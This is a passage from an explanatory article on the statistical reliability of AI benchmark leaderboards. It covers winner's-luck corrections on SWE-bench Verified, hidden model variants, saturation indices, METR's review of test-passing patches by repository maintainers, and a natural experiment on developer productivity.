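5. Multiply each average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a score on 268 tasks is noisier than one on 500.
6. Subtract the result from the published score of the entry in that place.

The ordinary version of this technique, the bootstrap, would draw 500 tasks each time. It works badly when models are nearly tied, because it treats small gaps in the published table as real. A smaller draw is noisier, so those gaps have less influence on which model wins.

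The correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, while the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also give each entry a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its results, and put entries in the same tier if their ranges share a rank. The leading tier has 13 of the 173 entries, all of which could plausibly rank sixth. With 95% ranges, the tier grows to 24 entries.

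The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of these gains were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. The comparison is rough because each earlier record was also a winner's score and included some luck. A series of small gains can also add up to a real improvement, even if most are too small to confirm individually.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The table shows five of them, including the smallest and largest corrections.

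| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Correction (points) | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 3.86 | 19 |

The correction was larger than one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The two largest corrections were for tests with 50 tasks, but the leader's margin also matters. Tau2 Telecom, a customer service test, has just 114 tasks but a very small correction, because its leader was far enough ahead that luck rarely changed the winner. When the top scores are close, halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks.

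To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored the winner on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the gap between the winner's two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73, removing most of the excess. It adjusts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so a contaminated model would keep its advantage.

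### Comparing neighbours task by task

Auditors can also compare two models task by task, as Miller recommends. *Coding Agents Have Converged* did this for the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified in July 2026, using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved any of these tasks.

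A typical pair of neighbours disagreed on 61 tasks, split 31 to 30, so their scores differed by one task. Ruling out chance at the usual 95% level would require a split of at least 39 to 22, a lead of 17 tasks. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close to passing the test.

The leaders are hard to separate partly because they solve many of the same tasks. All of the top ten solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and none solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 affected their order. On the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Scores there ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, so neighbours were often much further apart.

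Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found a similar lack of separation between neighbouring models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 391 of 394 leads lacked statistical support. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and a lead needed about 1.64 to pass their test.

A table of 395 models has to place many of them very close together, and failing to separate 200th place from 201st doesn't cast doubt on the difference between 10th and 300th. In the SWE-bench Verified top thirty, no neighbours could be separated, but 194 of the 435 possible pairs differed significantly. A strict correction for multiple comparisons reduced that to 41.

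### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

Even a lead that passes such a test could come from choosing the luckiest of many private versions. Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a company tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being good evidence that its model was better than its rival's.

They assume the worst case, in which every hidden variant is as good as the rival. They then find the largest k for which the highest-scoring of k variants would have at most a 5% chance of leading by the published amount or more. That k is the number of variants the lead can withstand.

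The calculation is easy if the variants' leads vary independently. For a lead of z standard errors, the chance is

1 − Φ(z)^k

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The top model on the leaderboard's first version led by 2.61 standard errors. A single variant would get a lead this large by luck 0.45% of the time. With 11 variants the chance is 4.9%, and with 12 it is above 5%, so the lead can withstand 11. With 27 variants, the number Singh and colleagues counted for Meta on Chatbot Arena, the chance would be about 12%.

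A lead can withstand more variants if the variants' errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of at least 0.56, the same lead can withstand 17 variants. To withstand 27, it would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. The third-placed model's lead of 1.81 standard errors cannot withstand even three variants. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors can withstand 27 at a correlation of 0.56.

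The correlation is hard to determine because it depends on how the leaderboard calculates its score. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on GSM8K and MMLU. When all the questions were pooled, the variants' marks had a correlation of about 0.90. But when the score was a plain average of the two benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.46. MMLU has 14,042 questions and GSM8K only 1,319, so most of the chance variation in the average comes from GSM8K, where the variants were much less alike.

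Treating MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample changed the answer again and raised the correlation to 0.92. Auditors can therefore reach different verdicts on the same lead, depending on what they assume was chosen at random.

None of this shows whether a company on the Open LLM Leaderboard tested hidden variants. The method also assumes that the company fixed its set of variants in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer who uses each score to design the next version. Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask for the number of variants and a record showing that the developer chose them before seeing any benchmark results.

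### Sixty benchmarks and their saturation

Leads become harder to establish as a benchmark approaches saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks with an index based on the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. They divide the gap by its estimated standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

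The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. It was at least 0.7, which the study classes as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those 29.

These counts depend heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. The usual formula divides by the number of tasks, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%. The index is 0.86 (high) with √n but 0.05 (low) with n. When the team switched to n for all 60 benchmarks, their order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

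A high index also doesn't always mean that models have mastered the tasks. The five best models could all score about 30%, too close together to separate. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and note that a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. If the top models are close together near the maximum on a well-made test, saturation suggests that they have mastered the tasks.

The study found no detectable difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to support that conclusion. If, hypothetically, two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. Hidden tests should saturate anyway if models really improve. They are meant to make the scores before that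 point more trustworthy.

The evidence on ageing is weak too. Among benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant when age was considered alone. When the team analysed many properties together, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent effects, but 60 benchmarks is a small sample for separating overlapping influences. For example, older benchmarks were also more likely to have documented faults.

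Larger tests had lower saturation, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated. Adding tasks shrinks the standard error, so the same gap between first and fifth place gives a lower index.

Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The study cites ARC-AGI as an example that had resisted saturation. By the end of 2026, models running in their developers' own harnesses had scored 97.5% or more on the hidden games in ARC-AGI's third version.

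### Would another team get the same score?

Readers often assume that another team could reproduce a benchmark score, that the model would do about as well on new tasks, and that a model with a higher score is more useful. The first assumption can be true of a benchmark even when the other two are false.

Scores are harder to reproduce when they depend on the computer used. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined three benchmarks in which an agent must make a program run faster. Each task comes with a reference solution that should meet the benchmark's requirements. When the experimenters ran these solutions repeatedly on different machines, many failed to do so on some runs.

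| Benchmark | Reference solutions tested | Valid in every run |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 |

SWE-Perf did worst because many of its reference solutions hardly changed the running time, so small fluctuations could decide whether they passed.

Eight submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. The two leaderboards rank nine of the 28 possible pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 14 for two random orderings. The difference is partly due to SWE-fficiency's scoring rule, which gives a submission's ten worst tasks between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight. A few bad results can therefore outweigh hundreds of good ones, and reproducing every measurement exactly would not prevent this.

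### Does the ranking hold on new tasks?

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a leaderboard's most important property is its predictive validity, meaning how well the ranking of models on tasks developers have seen matches the ranking on new ones. A model's average score on the old tasks matters less, because people choosing a model want to know how it will do on their own tasks.

The easiest check is to split a benchmark at random and compare the rankings on the two parts. The paper considers this a very weak test. Failing it is a serious problem for a ranking, but passing it shows little, because both parts come from the same collection and share its faults. If a model can score well on half of SWE-bench Verified by remembering code from Django, it can probably do the same on the other half.

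Rebuilt tests such as GSM1k are a stricter check because their questions are new. Models ranked in broadly the same order on these tests, but the new questions closely resembled the old ones, so this is little evidence of how models would rank on a different kind of problem.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

The most direct way to check whether a model's work is useful is to show it to the people who would have to use it. On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request (PR), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked how many solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests would also satisfy a maintainer.

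Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could accept a patch or request changes, and had to give their main reason for rejecting one.

Maintainers can reject human solutions too, so METR mixed in 47 of the original ones, all of which the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

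Even with this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By the adjusted figure, a little over 40% of the passing patches fell short of the human standard.

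The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's margin of error doesn't include. The 68% human rate comes from only 47 patches, so its standard error is about 7 points. If the human rate were one standard error higher, the gap would be about 27 points. If it were one standard error lower, the gap would be about 20 points, which is still large.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the reported fault or broke other code, and others for quality problems, such as ignoring the project's style. The mix of reasons differed between models. Newer Claude models improved partly by writing cleaner code, which the tests don't measure, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than theirs. Two models with equal scores could therefore leave a maintainer with very different amounts of work.

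METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where a valid patch had failed. OpenAI's audit found far more flawed tests among the tasks its o3 model often failed. The two results are compatible because a patch that fails a flawed test may be wrong anyway, and METR's sample was too small to rule out valid patches failing on nearly 20% of tasks.

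METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise a patch after review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. But the review was easier than usual in one respect, because METR told maintainers not to require new tests with each patch.

Scores on the tests also rose faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that led the field when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. This is little evidence that the gap is widening. If the gap stayed constant, scores would be a poor measure of how much work a model can finish but could still track improvement.

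### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

METR's maintainers reviewed old problems as an exercise, whereas *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Yining Hua, 2026) examined programmers' everyday work during a 19-day ban on access to Claude Fable 5. A US export control directive imposed the ban on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with Fable 5's 80.0%.

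The ban lets researchers compare the same people with and without the better-scoring model. Without the ban, a comparison could mislead because early adopters of new models may be more skilled or may save the strongest model for their hardest tasks. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

The method, called difference in differences, subtracts changes that affected everyone. If the share of pull requests merged fell by 3 points among Fable 5 users during the ban and by 2 points among the others, the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 would be 1 point. (These figures are invented.)

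Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also studied developers who switched to a newer Claude model at five other releases in 2026, and their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2). Across six upgrades, the number of pull requests merged per week rose by 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch (interval −4.9% to 10.2%).

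These results rule out a large effect on merge rates, but the merge rate is a poor measure of how much a better model helps. Developers already merged 94.5% of their pull requests before the upgrades, so the rate could rise by at most 5.5 points.

A merge was also weaker evidence of quality here than in METR's study. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the pull request's own author, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied with the work, but not that an independent reviewer would have been.

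Hua also checked some measures with more room to improve, including the share of pull requests merged within an hour, which started at about 75% and did not change detectably either. But none of the measures records how long the developer spent or how difficult the task was. If Fable 5 had let people finish the same pull requests in half the time and they had then stopped work early, the merge rate would have looked the same. Even the result for weekly merges is consistent with an increase of 10%, which many employers would consider worthwhile. The title's claim that developers did not get more work done is therefore stronger than the evidence.

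Fable 5 users also had limited exposure to the model. They had it for only three days before the ban, and in the two weeks after its return they named it in 27% of their pull requests. Hua estimates an effect of 2.7 points for a pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to 8.0.

Hua attributes this to developers mostly giving agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a model could be much better at the hard problems in SWE-Bench Pro but make little difference to developers' everyday work. The benefit might come later, as developers learn to give agents harder work.

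Hua cites two studies that did find gains. In an experiment, each year of model progress cut the time people needed for assigned tasks by about 8%. In the other study, contributions to open-source Python packages rose after a 2022 upgrade to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Time saved is closer to what an employer cares about than a merge rate, although assigned tasks may differ from the work people choose for themselves.

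*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a position paper, extends the argument beyond software, holding that systems with strong scores often fail to bring reliable benefits in education and health care. One concern is that people mistake performance with AI help for lasting ability. For example, a student might get better marks with a chatbot but learn less, and a score for the chatbot alone would not reveal this.

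### The case that leaderboards track progress

Different benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order, which is the best evidence that leaderboards measure real differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Leaked answers or luck on particular tests alone would not explain this much agreement.

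Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number for each model, calculated from 39 benchmarks, closely reproduces most of the model's individual scores. Epoch calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

The benchmarks agree partly because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Any two benchmarks that include both a 2019 model and a 2025 model will therefore rank those two in the same order. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age, but that correlation is little help in predicting which of two seven-year-olds knows more words. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations. Some pairs of benchmarks in its analysis also have as few as five models in common.

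In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tried to remove the effect of time. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026 and included 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks studied. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain such a pattern. In Zhu's analysis, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and newer models tended to score higher on it. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The remaining share suggests that the benchmarks have more in common than a tendency to rank newer models higher, although the size of the fall is very uncertain. The adjustment also removes some real progress, since later models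 are better partly because of better training.

Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as writing professional documents or handling a bank's customer service. Zhu predicted each model's score on one of these four from its average on the other 11 benchmarks, and the prediction explained 77% of the variation. Using a more detailed profile of the model's strengths raised this to 81%. A model's average score is therefore a good guide to how it will do on a new benchmark of this kind.

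However, these predictions are only about benchmark scores, and Zhu had no outside measure of usefulness to check them against. All 12 benchmarks could reward the same habits, such as following a test's format or solving neatly defined problems, and a company could improve those habits without improving its model's ordinary work as much. METR's study did have an outside measure, maintainers' judgments of patches, and its results were mixed. The share of patches that satisfied both the tests and the maintainers rose substantially from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the tests overstated every model's success, by more than 20 points on average.

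Agreement is also much weaker in some areas than in others. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis of 56 benchmarks which found that safety tests meant to measure the same concept often agree only weakly. In another study it cites, researchers tested six models for manipulative behaviour in six settings, and the average rank correlation between settings was only 0.055. A leaderboard based on one setting would therefore have been almost useless for predicting how the models ranked in the others.
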